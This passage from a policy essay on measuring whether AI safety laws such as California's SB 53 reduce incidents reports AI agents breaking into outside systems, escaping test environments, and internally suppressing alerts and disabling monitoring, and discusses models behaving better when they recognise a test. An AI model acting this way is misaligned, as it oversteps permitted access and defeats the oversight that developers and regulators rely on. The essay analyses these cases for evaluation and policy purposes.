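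| By mid-November 2026 | Meta | AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have | Apparently not |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the law requires a report of a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The other break-ins seem to fall outside the law for the same reason. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) describes the reporting threshold as high and says advocates of stricter rules want California to lower it to cover more such incidents.

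New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so their laws would probably not have covered the break-ins either. Under the EU's rules, a break-in could qualify if it seriously harmed property or violated people's fundamental rights, for example by exposing their personal data.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This might also be reportable in California, even though it did not involve an outside system, depending on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

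The number of incidents therefore depends heavily on who counts them. The table contains six break-ins, if Meta's disclosure counts as one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. In a lawsuit on 16 November, California claimed that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Possibly none of these met SB 53's definition.

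### Did the break-ins show that SB 53 failed?

Suppose an evaluator finds no break-ins by developers' own agents in the eleven months before SB 53 and six in the eleven months after it. If nothing had changed, each break-in would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of all six falling after the law would be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. The evaluator might therefore report that SB 53 had significantly increased incidents.

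This result holds only if developers used their agents equally in both periods. If they used agents 54% more after the law took effect, the chance that all six break-ins would happen in that period rises to 5%. If they used agents ten times as much, it rises to 56%. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how many hours their agents work, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the number of break-ins per hour of agent work.

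The agents also became more capable. An agent that can't escape its test environment won't break into another company, however carelessly its developer monitors it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, describes risks that were hypothetical when California passed the law and that developers have since documented, including models that exploited previously unknown software flaws. Developers would probably have built these models with or without SB 53, so the 2025 record of weaker models can't show how many break-ins there would have been in 2026 without the law.

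Disclosure increased too. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for and found similar incidents, and OpenAI began publishing some of them voluntarily. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, although the tests involved went back to April. An evaluator checking at the end of June would have found none of the dated incidents in the table and might have concluded that SB 53 was working well. A month later, the evaluator would have found four break-ins, some of which might already have happened by June.

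California's lawsuit shows that the record can grow without any new incidents. Its figure of more than 80 losses of control is higher than the number OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found, according to NPR. The figure is the state's account of what OpenAI told state investigators, and a court has yet to examine it.

The six break-ins may also have fewer than six causes. Anthropic's first three all happened in misconfigured tests. If one setup mistake led to all three, the six break-ins have at most four independent causes, and the chance that all four would come after the law is 6.25%, which is no longer statistically significant. One contractor's error could also cause break-ins at several companies if they all hired that contractor to build their test environments. The 80 losses of control at OpenAI probably share causes too, since they happened during testing at a single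 company.

The result may be completely different if the evaluator uses SB 53's own definition instead. There were apparently no critical safety incidents of the catastrophic kind in the eleven months before the law or the eleven months after it, and comparing zero with zero cannot show whether the law worked. A supporter could still say that California had gone a year without a catastrophe, and a critic could say that break-ins had soared in the same year.

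### How could a transparency law prevent a break-in?

SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they do about risk. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could publish an honest account of weak safeguards and still comply.

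The law prevents an incident through a series of steps. A developer publishes its framework, and customers, journalists, employees or officials notice a weakness in it. The developer then improves its safeguards because they press it to or because it expects them to, and the better safeguards stop an incident that would otherwise have happened. The effect shrinks if any step fails. If the law leads developers responsible for half of all incidents to improve their safeguards, and the improvements prevent a fifth of those developers' incidents, the total falls by 10%. As calculated earlier, detecting a reduction that small takes about 1,490 incidents before a law and 1,340 after it.

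The law affects some companies more directly, because it requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. This gives them a reason to keep to their own rules, but also a reason to promise less.

Large developers may not have had to change much to comply. Cal OES, the state office that receives the reports, acknowledges that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though it says not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. If a law mainly requires what companies were already doing, incidents would have been about as common without it. Any effect would come mostly from developers that had been less open and from new duties, such as reporting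 incidents to the state.

The break-ins also happened at a stage that SB 53 does not cover in much detail. On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to add explicit duties to monitor models during training and testing, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. SB 53 already requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use. But OpenAI's request suggests that a company could have followed the law closely and still tested its agents without adequate monitoring.

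None of this means SB 53 has failed at its own purpose, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy, since acting too early may lock in ineffective rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. By that standard, a rise in disclosed incidents could be a success. But most of the public evidence about the 2026 break-ins came from voluntary disclosures, outside researchers and a state investigation, and the state said the best-known break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

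### Are developers complying?

If developers ignored SB 53, its lack of effect would reveal little about whether transparency works. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and a transparency report, but checking whether it follows the framework is much harder, and outsiders can't see the incident reports or the summaries of internal risks.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued before the law took effect that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but events in 2026 fit its prediction fairly well. The state learned of the 80 losses of control during an attorney general's investigation that followed a public attack on another company.

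The lawsuit also offers some evidence on whether companies' public statements match their practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its products, obstructed the state's investigation and discouraged employees from raising concerns. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the legal grounds as public nuisance and unfair business practices, which apply to businesses in general. A ruling against OpenAI on those grounds would not by itself establish that it had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

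Two research reports from the autumn assess the design of these laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That argument could be correct even if nobody had measured how such laws affect incidents.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues treat several basic questions as still undecided in California, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also conclude that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. An evaluator should therefore not assume that SB 53 was fully implemented on 1 January 2026.

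Independent audits would provide better evidence of compliance if the auditors are independent in practice. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. A panel of experts has suggested that state officials could assign auditors so that companies no longer choose their own (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

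In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for about a month, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Many incidents have been added to the public record in the ten months since, but very little that would help estimate the law's effect.

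### California's first incident summary

For the summary due on 1 January 2027, the law requires Cal OES to combine and anonymise information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state had not released any figures by the end of November 2026.

The summary may well list very few incidents or none. Zero could mean that nothing met the definition, that developers failed to recognise or report incidents that did, or that the office had not yet reviewed the reports. An evaluator also can't tell from a total without company names whether five incidents happened at five developers or at one, which matters when incidents share a cause.

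The summary could also count incidents in a later year than they happened, because it covers them by when the office reviewed them, and the 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If a model deceived its developer in April and the developer noticed in late December, the incident could first appear in the summary for 2027. So could an incident that happened and was discovered on 20 December, because the developer would have until 4 January to report it. With such small totals, these delays could make a rise in incidents look like a fall. An evaluator would need the date of each incident, which the reports contain but the summary may leave out.

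The summary could still reveal incidents that nobody has made public, especially cases of deception inside companies. If it breaks incidents down by type and the definition stays the same, it will also provide a baseline for later years.

### What else changed in 2026

The definition may soon change. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would require companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The recommendations would also have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let officials order an emergency shutdown or limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has already drafted the legislation and wants lawmakers,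 who return to Sacramento on 7 December, to pass it before he leaves office.

Suppose developers lost control of their agents 80 times in 2026 and 80 times in 2027, but reported no incidents in 2026. If the new definition covers every loss of control, the official count would rise from 0 to 80 solely because the definition changed. But another proposal would help evaluators by requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which could serve as a rough measure of exposure for agents that do this work.

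Many other changes during 2026 could have affected incidents or the reporting of them:

- By June, a federal executive order had adopted a voluntary standard for frontier AI safety, and two members of Congress had released a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years, as Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes.
- In the middle of the year, Illinois enacted SB 315, and developers may have begun preparing for it and for New York's law.
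- On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models.
- On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had strengthened containment, expanded monitoring and slowed some of its training. It had also temporarily paused part of its work on frontier models.
- In September, Newsom signed dozens of AI bills. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend stricter safety rules and to speed up two new laws on AI auditors.
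- On 29 September, major AI companies signed a nonbinding agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly.
- On 16 November, California sued OpenAI.

### Why nobody can separate these causes yet

Suppose break-ins fell by half from July to August. The drop would combine the effects of the EU's new enforcement powers, OpenAI's safeguards and anything else that changed that month. OpenAI's safeguards could have halved break-ins while the EU's powers had no effect, or the reverse, or each could have multiplied break-ins by about 0.71. Monthly counts would be the same in all three cases, so recording more break-ins would not help tell them apart.

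Weekly counts could separate some of these changes, but they could not separate the 16 November lawsuit from the proposals released two days later. Companies also rarely change their practices in a single day. OpenAI's precautions began before it described them on 18 August, and its staff may have become more careful as soon as they learned of the Hugging Face breach.

An interrupted time series of break-ins would have almost no earlier data to project from, because there is little or no record of such incidents before 2026. If the evaluator started the series in January and treated August as the interruption, SB 53 would already apply in the months before August. The analysis might then estimate the effect of what happened in August, but not the effect of SB 53.

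A comparison group would not solve the problem either. Only a few companies can build models this capable, and those that sell them worldwide are subject to several of the laws at once. Smaller developers outside the laws mostly lack agents that could break out of a secure test environment, so they would have few such incidents anyway. Comparing Californian users with users elsewhere fails because the effects of California's law spill over to users outside the state.

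OpenAI's pause is slightly easier to study because it applied to one company. An evaluator could compare OpenAI's incidents with those at Anthropic, Google and Meta over the same months. But if the pause had no effect and the four companies were otherwise alike, OpenAI would still have the largest fall in incidents one time in four by chance. The other companies may also have become more cautious after July, which would make the pause look less effective than it was. And a company that runs fewer agents will tend to have fewer incidents for that reason alone, as Cruise did after it stopped driving its robotaxis.

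The overlap will probably get worse. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day California's first summary is due. If lawmakers pass Newsom's proposals in December, SB 53 may have operated in its original form for little more than a year.

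## How could an evaluation give an answer sooner?

If a catastrophe happens once every twenty years on average, an evaluator needs about sixty years without one before its absence counts as evidence that a law works. Few legislators would wait that long. An evaluator can get an answer sooner by counting events that are more common than the harm. Lawmakers can help by randomly choosing which companies must comply first and by collecting the right data from the beginning.

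### Counting near misses

Serious harm often follows a series of smaller failures. In the sequence that Wei and Heim describe, a system first has a flaw, such as a coding agent's tendency to ignore limits on its permissions. Somebody then uses the system where the flaw matters, for example by connecting the agent to a hospital's files. This can lead to a near miss or actual harm. The earlier steps usually happen more often than the harm, so an evaluation has more events to count.

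Suppose near misses fall from 60 to 30 over equal periods before and after a law. The rate ratio is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.78. If there is one harmful incident for every ten near misses, harmful incidents fall from 6 to 3. That ratio is also 0.5, but its interval is 0.13 to 2.0, so the harmful incidents alone could not show whether the law helped.

Near misses are one of several outcomes that an evaluator could substitute for harm, much as doctors measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. A company can improve any of them without becoming safer:

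| Substitute outcome | Example | How it could improve without better safety |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Staff stop an agent before it deletes files | Staff check fewer of the agent's logs |
| Precursor events | One safeguard fails while the others hold | The company makes its alarms less sensitive |
| Security findings | Outside testers find a way to steal a model | The company limits what the testers may attack |
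| Compliance | The company follows its published safety framework | The company promises less in the framework |
| Safety-test results | A model refuses to help with a simulated attack | The developer trains the model on the test questions |

For example, a company might find 60 near misses in a year by reading all of its agents' logs. If the agents are just as dangerous the next year but the company reads only half of the logs, it will find about 30. The evaluator would calculate the same ratio of 0.5 and the same narrow interval. The evaluator therefore needs to know what share of the logs the company read, and an outsider should check a random sample of the rest.

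Penalties can make underreporting worse. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn from mistakes and punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. They suggest that the two goals may require separate systems.

### When a fall in near misses means less harm

Even an honest count of near misses can mislead. The number of harmful incidents equals the number of near misses multiplied by the number of harmful incidents per near miss, so

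rate ratio for harm = rate ratio for near misses × change in harm per near miss

The two rate ratios are equal only if the law does not change the chance that a dangerous event ends in harm and affects harm only through near misses.

A good law could easily break the first condition. Suppose there are 60 near misses and 6 harmful incidents a year, and a law requires companies to install a monitor that stops half of the harmful incidents before they cause harm. Those three become near misses, so near misses rise from 60 to 63 while harmful incidents fall from 6 to 3. An evaluator who counted only near misses would conclude that the law had made things slightly worse.

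The opposite can happen if companies respond to a law by fixing the simple faults that staff nearly always catch. Near misses might then fall from 60 to 30 while harmful incidents stay at 6. A law could also lead a company to move engineers from defending against hackers to monitoring its own agents. Near misses involving agents might fall while hackers steal more data.

The data can rarely show whether a law has changed the amount of harm per near miss. If near misses fall from 60 to 30 and harmful incidents from 6 to 3, the harm per near miss appears unchanged, but the interval for that change runs from a factor of 0.23 to 4.3. The interval is wide because it depends on the same few harmful incidents that the evaluator was trying not to rely on. The evaluator therefore has to argue from how the law works. Near misses are a reasonable outcome to measure for a rule that stops agents from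 getting dangerous permissions, but a poor one for a rule that requires emergency shutdown switches.

### Nuclear power's precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has counted near-accidents at nuclear power plants since 1979. Severe accidents are so rare that their risk is very hard to measure from accidents alone (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022, *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*). The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme instead examines smaller failures and estimates how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core.

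The law requires plant operators to report safety failures to the NRC. Compliance is "virtually absolute" because inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties are severe, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004). Analysts put each serious event into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that further equipment failures or operator mistakes would have led from the event to core damage. If a fault lasted for months without causing an emergency, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage over that time. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, as an "important" precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

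The NRC received 165 event reports in 2024 and found ten precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Two of the ten came from the same generator fault at Susquehanna, which has two reactors, so the ten had at most nine separate causes.

The most serious precursors show how much such a record can add. US commercial reactors have had no core-damage accident since Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident count is zero for every decade since. But NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) lists 12 significant precursors in the 1980s, three in the 1990s, one in the 2000s and none in the 2010s. If the rate had stayed constant from the 1980s to the 1990s, there would be only about a 2% chance that three or fewer of those 15 events would fall in the 1990s. The precursor in the 2000s was at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found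 damage to the reactor vessel's lid and other faults. The NRC estimated that these problems increased the probability of core damage by six in 1,000.

The fall is probably real, but changes in method could explain part of it. Analysts replaced or revised their plant models several times in those years, and from 1992 they gave plants credit for backup equipment that earlier analyses had left out. The definition of a precursor also changed. Analysts found 63 precursors in 1987, but the main part of that year's report included only the 33 above the new threshold of one in a million. Sattison concludes that it "would not be appropriate" to work out overall risk trends from the programme's reports.

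One remedy is to analyse old and new events with the same model. Ayoub and colleagues built simplified models for the two main reactor types so that they could measure every event in the same way. These models give only order-of-magnitude estimates, but a consistent error matters less in a comparison of two periods.

### Do the nuclear indicators predict accidents?

The number of precursors and the risk they represent can move in opposite directions. Analysts found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979, about 15 a year, and 58 in 1980 and 1981, or 29 a year (Sattison describes the yearly numbers as about the same). But the later events were less dangerous, and the estimated rate of severe core damage fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years to 0.16.

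The fall does not prove that the many safety changes regulators ordered after Three Mile Island worked. Sattison attributes the fall partly to more reliable systems and added protection. But the earlier period ended with the accident that prompted the changes, so regression toward the mean could explain some of the fall. Two years is also a short time in which to see the rare events that make up most of the risk.

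Totals can hide changes even within one decade. Reyes (2004), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, reported no trend in the number of precursors from 1993 to 2002. Over the same years, precursors with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 became less common, while the mildest ones became more common. Precursors that began with an actual disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, fell to a seventh of their earlier rate, while those that staff found as hidden faults doubled. Tests, inspections and engineering reviews reveal hidden faults, so some of that increase may be due to staff looking harder.

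The NRC also adds up the probabilities for all precursors in a year and divides by the number of reactor-years. Reyes reports that the average from 1993 to 2002 was within a factor of ten of the core-damage rates that plant operators calculated from their own risk models. Those rates averaged about 6 per 100,000 reactor-years. This compares one set of models with another, so it doesn't show that either predicts real accidents. About 20% of the precursors also involved a failure that the plant's own model did not explicitly include.

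The accident record can't settle the question either. At a rate of 6 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, a hundred reactors would have one about every 170 years. If the true rate were three times as high, they would still have a 44% chance of going 45 years without one.

The indicator is also too imprecise to detect modest changes. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 and finds no significant trend. If they had split evenly between the two halves of the decade, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio would run from 0.63 to 1.58. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk. The figures also don't show how many precursors there would have been under weaker oversight, so Hunter goes too far in taking the absence of a rising trend as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective.

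An AI regulator would have a harder job than the NRC. Nuclear analysts can estimate how often a pump or generator fails, because plants have used similar equipment for decades. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that an AI agent's escape from a test environment would end in catastrophe. A regulator could still ask experts to sort near misses into a few levels of severity, as long as they used the same written criteria every year. It should also keep the original evidence, so later analysts can sort old events again when the criteria improve.

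### Can safety tests replace incidents?

A standard safety test can supply thousands of trials in a day without harming anyone. Suppose a developer's model takes a forbidden action in 200 of 10,000 test tasks before a law, and its next model does so in 100 of 10,000 after the law. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.64.

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is in a test. Suppose an older and a newer model both take forbidden actions in 4% of the tasks they don't recognise as tests, and in none of those they do. If the older model recognises half of the test tasks, it fails 2% of all test tasks. If the newer model recognises three-quarters, it fails 1%. The failure rate in the test has halved, but both models would still take forbidden actions in 4% of real tasks. Running more trials would measure the test failure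 rate more precisely without correcting this discrepancy.

Testers could make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building the tasks from records of real use. They could also check a random sample of real use, while protecting users' privacy, and compare its failure rate with the test's. If the gap between the two rates grows from one model to the next, the test has become a worse guide to real use.

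The tests also change, because developers replace old tasks once models find them too easy. Suppose an older model failed 2% of last year's test and a newer one fails 2% of this year's. The evaluator can't tell which is safer without running both models on the same test. If the older model fails 4% of this year's tasks, the newer one has half its failure rate. This comparison would require developers to keep old models available, and testers to keep some tasks secret so that developers can't train on them.

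The number of models tested also matters. Ten thousand trials give a precise result for one model, but models differ for many reasons besides the law. With two models from before a law and two from after it, the later models would have the two lowest failure rates one time in six by chance.

Tests done before release can also miss problems. Wei and Heim point out that some capabilities may appear only after people start using a model. The proposal in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) would give evaluators a way to check for this. Before releasing a model, a developer would write out its argument that the model does not threaten national security, with evidence for each claim. It might claim that the model can't help a technical user without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any later event that weakened a claim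 would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it.

If a model passed its tests but produced many such incidents, the tests would be a poor substitute for real outcomes. The proposal would also record near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. But a developer who had made few or vague claims would have less to report, so a regulator would need to set a standard list of claims before comparing companies.

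### Inspections by lottery

If chance decides which companies a law affects, the unaffected companies can serve as a comparison group. Regulators normally inspect workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, so those workplaces already differ from the rest before they are inspected. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even when researchers match similar workplaces.

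California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which let researchers avoid this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates were 9.4% lower in the inspected group, according to *OSHA Inspections* (Blanding, 2012). Levine (2012) told Congress that the costs of compensating injured workers were also 26% lower, and that the researchers had found no effect on employment, wages or sales.

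If both estimates are right, the average cost per injury fell by about 18%. The inspections may have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones, which a count of injuries alone would not have shown.

The lottery decided which workplaces were inspected, but the same safety law applied to all of them, so the result is an estimate of what inspections add to a law. It may understate the benefit of having an inspection programme, because workplaces that knew they might be picked could have become more careful too.

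Random selection removes selection bias but doesn't reduce the number of events needed. Even in a simple comparison of two equal groups, detecting a 9.4% reduction with 80% power takes about 1,700 injuries in one group and 1,500 in the other. Workplace injuries are common enough for that, but too few serious AI incidents have been recorded so far.

### What can a lottery do with four developers?

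If a regulator picks two of four frontier developers for inspection, there are six possible pairs. The two inspected companies would both do better than the other two by luck one time in six, or 17%. With three of six companies there are 20 possible groups, so a perfect result would just reach the 5% level. The result would miss that level if even one uninspected company happened to do better than an inspected one.

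Random start dates can give an evaluation more information from a few companies. Suppose a new duty begins for one company in each of four successive quarters, and a lottery picks the order from the 24 possible ones. Evaluators then check which order best matches the drops in incidents at each company. If the duty had no effect, the chance that the true order would match best is one in 24, or about 4%. This works only if each company has enough incidents or near misses for a drop to be visible, because a company with none would fit any start date equally well.

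Staggering may also make the duty look less effective than it is, because a developer that starts last may prepare early or copy the safeguards of the one that started first. Some people will object to leaving any developer without a safeguard that the state considers necessary. The objection is weaker when there are too few qualified auditors to visit every developer at once, because some would have to wait anyway.

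A regulator could get many more comparisons by holding the lottery within companies, for example by choosing at random which weeks an outside monitor watches a developer's agents. Four developers would then provide 208 company-weeks a year. This would work only if the monitor's effect faded quickly. If a fault found in a monitored week stays fixed afterward, the following unmonitored weeks are safer too, and the comparison understates the monitor's effect. The evaluator would also need to measure near misses in the same way every week. Otherwise, more would be found in monitored weeks just because someone was watching.

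Even when a law has to apply to everyone at once, it can require companies to report incidents before its safety duties begin. If reporting starts in January and the other duties start a year later, the evaluator has a year of reports from before the safety duties began, covering the same companies and using the same definition of an incident. SB 53 had no such year, but if California adopts the broader reporting and safety standards that Governor Newsom proposed in November, it could start the reporting first.

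The first few months of reports may be incomplete while companies learn what to file, so the evaluator should probably leave them out. Companies may also become more careful as soon as they have to report, in which case the comparison would measure only the additional effect of the safety duties.

### Checking the results every quarter

Legislators will want to look at the data before an evaluation is finished, but each look is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Suppose a country expects three incidents a quarter without a law, and an evaluator tests the running total every quarter for a significant fall. If the law has no effect, a single test at the end of the year gives a false positive 4.6% of the time. Testing every quarter and stopping at the first significant result raises that to 9.3%. With large counts, a two-sided test repeated every quarter for five years gives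 a false positive about 25% of the time.

Researchers who monitor the safety of new vaccines face the same problem, since they check for side effects every week or month. One of their solutions is the maximised sequential probability ratio test. At each look, it compares the running total, c, with the total expected if nothing had changed, m. Under the Poisson model, if the true rate is r times the expected rate, the observed total is

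exp(m − r × m) × r^c

times as likely as it would be if nothing had changed. The value of r that makes this largest is c/m. Putting that value into the formula and taking the logarithm gives the test's score:

score = m − c + c × log(c/m)

Vaccine researchers use the score when c is greater than m, because they are looking for an increase in side effects. Someone evaluating a law would use it when c is less than m. If there have been no incidents, the last term is zero and the score is m.

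Before monitoring begins, the evaluator decides how long it will last and sets a threshold for the score. The threshold has to be high enough that an ineffective law would have at most a 5% chance of ever crossing it. For the country with three expected incidents a quarter and one year of monitoring, a threshold just above 3 works:

| End of quarter | Expected total without the law | Ordinary test finds a fall at | Sequential test finds a fall at |
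|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 incidents | No possible total |
| 2 | 6 | 1 or fewer | 1 or fewer |
| 3 | 9 | 3 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| 4 | 12 | 6 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Chance of a false alarm during the year | | 9.3% | 2.3% |

The chance of a false alarm is well below 5% because incidents come in whole numbers. With any lower threshold, a first quarter with no incidents would count as a success, and the chance of a false alarm would rise above 5%.

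Testing early reduces the chance of detecting an effect by the end of the year. If the law halves the rate, the sequential test has a 20% chance of detecting the fall within six months and a 36% chance within the year, compared with 61% for a single test at the end of the year. An evaluator who can't act on early results would therefore do better to wait. If early results could lead the state to repair a harmful law or extend a good one, getting them sooner may justify the lower chance of detection.

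This version of the test also assumes that the evaluator knows the expected total accurately, which is more realistic for a common side effect than for AI incidents. When the earlier record is short, the evaluator should use a version that allows for uncertainty in that record. No version corrects for changes in reporting or in how much people use AI.

### What an AI incident law should collect

These methods need more detailed reports than current laws require. SB 53, for example, requires only four basic items in each report. Nuclear operators file their reports in a standard format, following very detailed guidelines, and Sattison argues that reporting rules have to stay consistent for trends to be meaningful.

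Several people may also report the same event. In a US aviation database that Wei and Heim describe, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports on collisions with wildlife and added details to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. An AI database would need to combine such reports to avoid counting an incident twice.

An evaluator would need at least the following fields:

| Data field | What the evaluator can do with it |
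|---|---|
| A common incident number for all states and countries | Merge duplicate reports |
| A number for the underlying cause | Count separate causes when one fault leads to several incidents |
| Dates when the event began, ended, was discovered and was reported | Place it before or after the law and correct for late reports |
| The part of the legal definition it met, and the version of that definition | Recount old events when the definition changes |
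| Whether it caused harm, and the deaths, injuries and financial loss | Analyse near misses, minor harm and serious harm separately |
| What stopped it, if it was a near miss | Check whether the law changed the chance that a dangerous event ends in harm |
| The model, its version and the safeguards in use | Separate the law's effect from that of a new model |
| Whether it happened in testing, internal use or public use | Compare similar activities |
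| Locations of the developer, user and victim | Choose comparison groups and look for effects outside the state |
| Who discovered it and how | Detect changes in reporting |
| Monthly hours of agent operation, and the share of logs that staff checked | Calculate rates and allow for changes in how hard the company looked |
| A monthly statement from companies with nothing to report | Distinguish a month without incidents from a missing report |
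| The date each duty began for that company, and any inspections it received | Compare companies by start date or by the result of a lottery |

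## How should lawmakers decide when the estimate is inconclusive?

Better data will take years, and in the meantime lawmakers have to decide whether to keep, change or repeal existing laws. Many will receive an evaluation that found no significant effect. Before acting on it, they need to know whether the law had little effect or the study covered too few incidents to detect one.

### "No effect" and "no effect detected"

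"No effect was detected" is a much weaker claim than "the law had no effect", because the study may have been too small to detect one. The hypothetical country with 12 incidents in ten years is an extreme case. No result could have been significant after one year, so a finding of "no detectable effect" would have been certain before the year began and would provide no evidence about whether the law worked.

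Medical researchers have often mistaken a lack of evidence that two treatments differ for evidence that they don't. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared a drug with an injection procedure for patients with bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100. That gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about, which is no better than the usual false alarm rate when two treatments are identical. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

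Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Only five found a statistically significant reduction in deaths, but together the trials showed a reduction of 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the drugs' value because most of the trials had been inconclusive. States with similar AI laws could also be slow to recognise that the laws work if each state evaluated its own law and nobody combined the results.

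An evaluator can sometimes justify saying that a law does not work. Burton, writing for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane UK, says doctors can conclude this about a treatment when they have a large body of evidence and any remaining effect is trivially small. If lawmakers would ignore any change in incidents smaller than about 10%, an evaluator would need about 690 incidents in each of two equally long periods to show that a law's effect is that small, even if the two counts were identical.

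### How to report a weak result

Suppose incidents fall from 8 to 5 over equal periods. The rate ratio is 0.63, with an exact 95% interval of 0.16 to 2.2. Reporting only "no significant effect" would be correct but would omit nearly everything a legislator could use.

A better report would give the interval and explain that the evaluator can rule out a reduction of more than 84% and an increase to more than 2.2 times the earlier rate, but nothing in between. It should also give the smallest effect that the study could reliably have detected, which here is the prevention of nearly every incident. With about 8 incidents expected before the law, a two-sided test would have had an 81% chance of detecting a law that prevented every incident, and a lower chance of detecting a less effective law.

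Lawmakers can compare the estimate's confidence interval with the effect they hoped for. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a study that called removing children's adenoids ineffective against ear infections, even though its interval included an 18-percentage-point reduction in risk. If a legislature hoped a law would halve incidents, and the interval includes that reduction, the evaluation has not shown that the law fell short. The interval accounts only for chance, so the evaluator should also say how much changes in reporting or exposure could change the estimate.

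### A decision that does not wait for the estimate

Lawmakers can often work out how effective a law would have to be, even when nobody can measure how effective it is. Suppose a law costs $200 million a year, and without it there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs $100 billion. (All of these figures are invented.) The expected loss without the law is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. To pay for itself, the law has to prevent at least this share of disasters:

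break-even share = yearly cost of the law / (yearly chance of a disaster × cost of a disaster)

Here that is $200 million divided by $1 billion, or 20%, so a law that cuts the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% just breaks even.

No evaluator could confirm a 20% reduction in the risk of disaster by counting disasters. The chance of thirty years without one is 74% if the law does nothing and 79% if it cuts the risk by 20%, so a record like that would be almost no evidence either way. Detecting the reduction with 80% power would take about 35,500 years of records before the law and as many after it. Lawmakers have to use near misses, safety tests and the way the law is supposed to work to judge whether a 20% reduction is believable.

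The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs:

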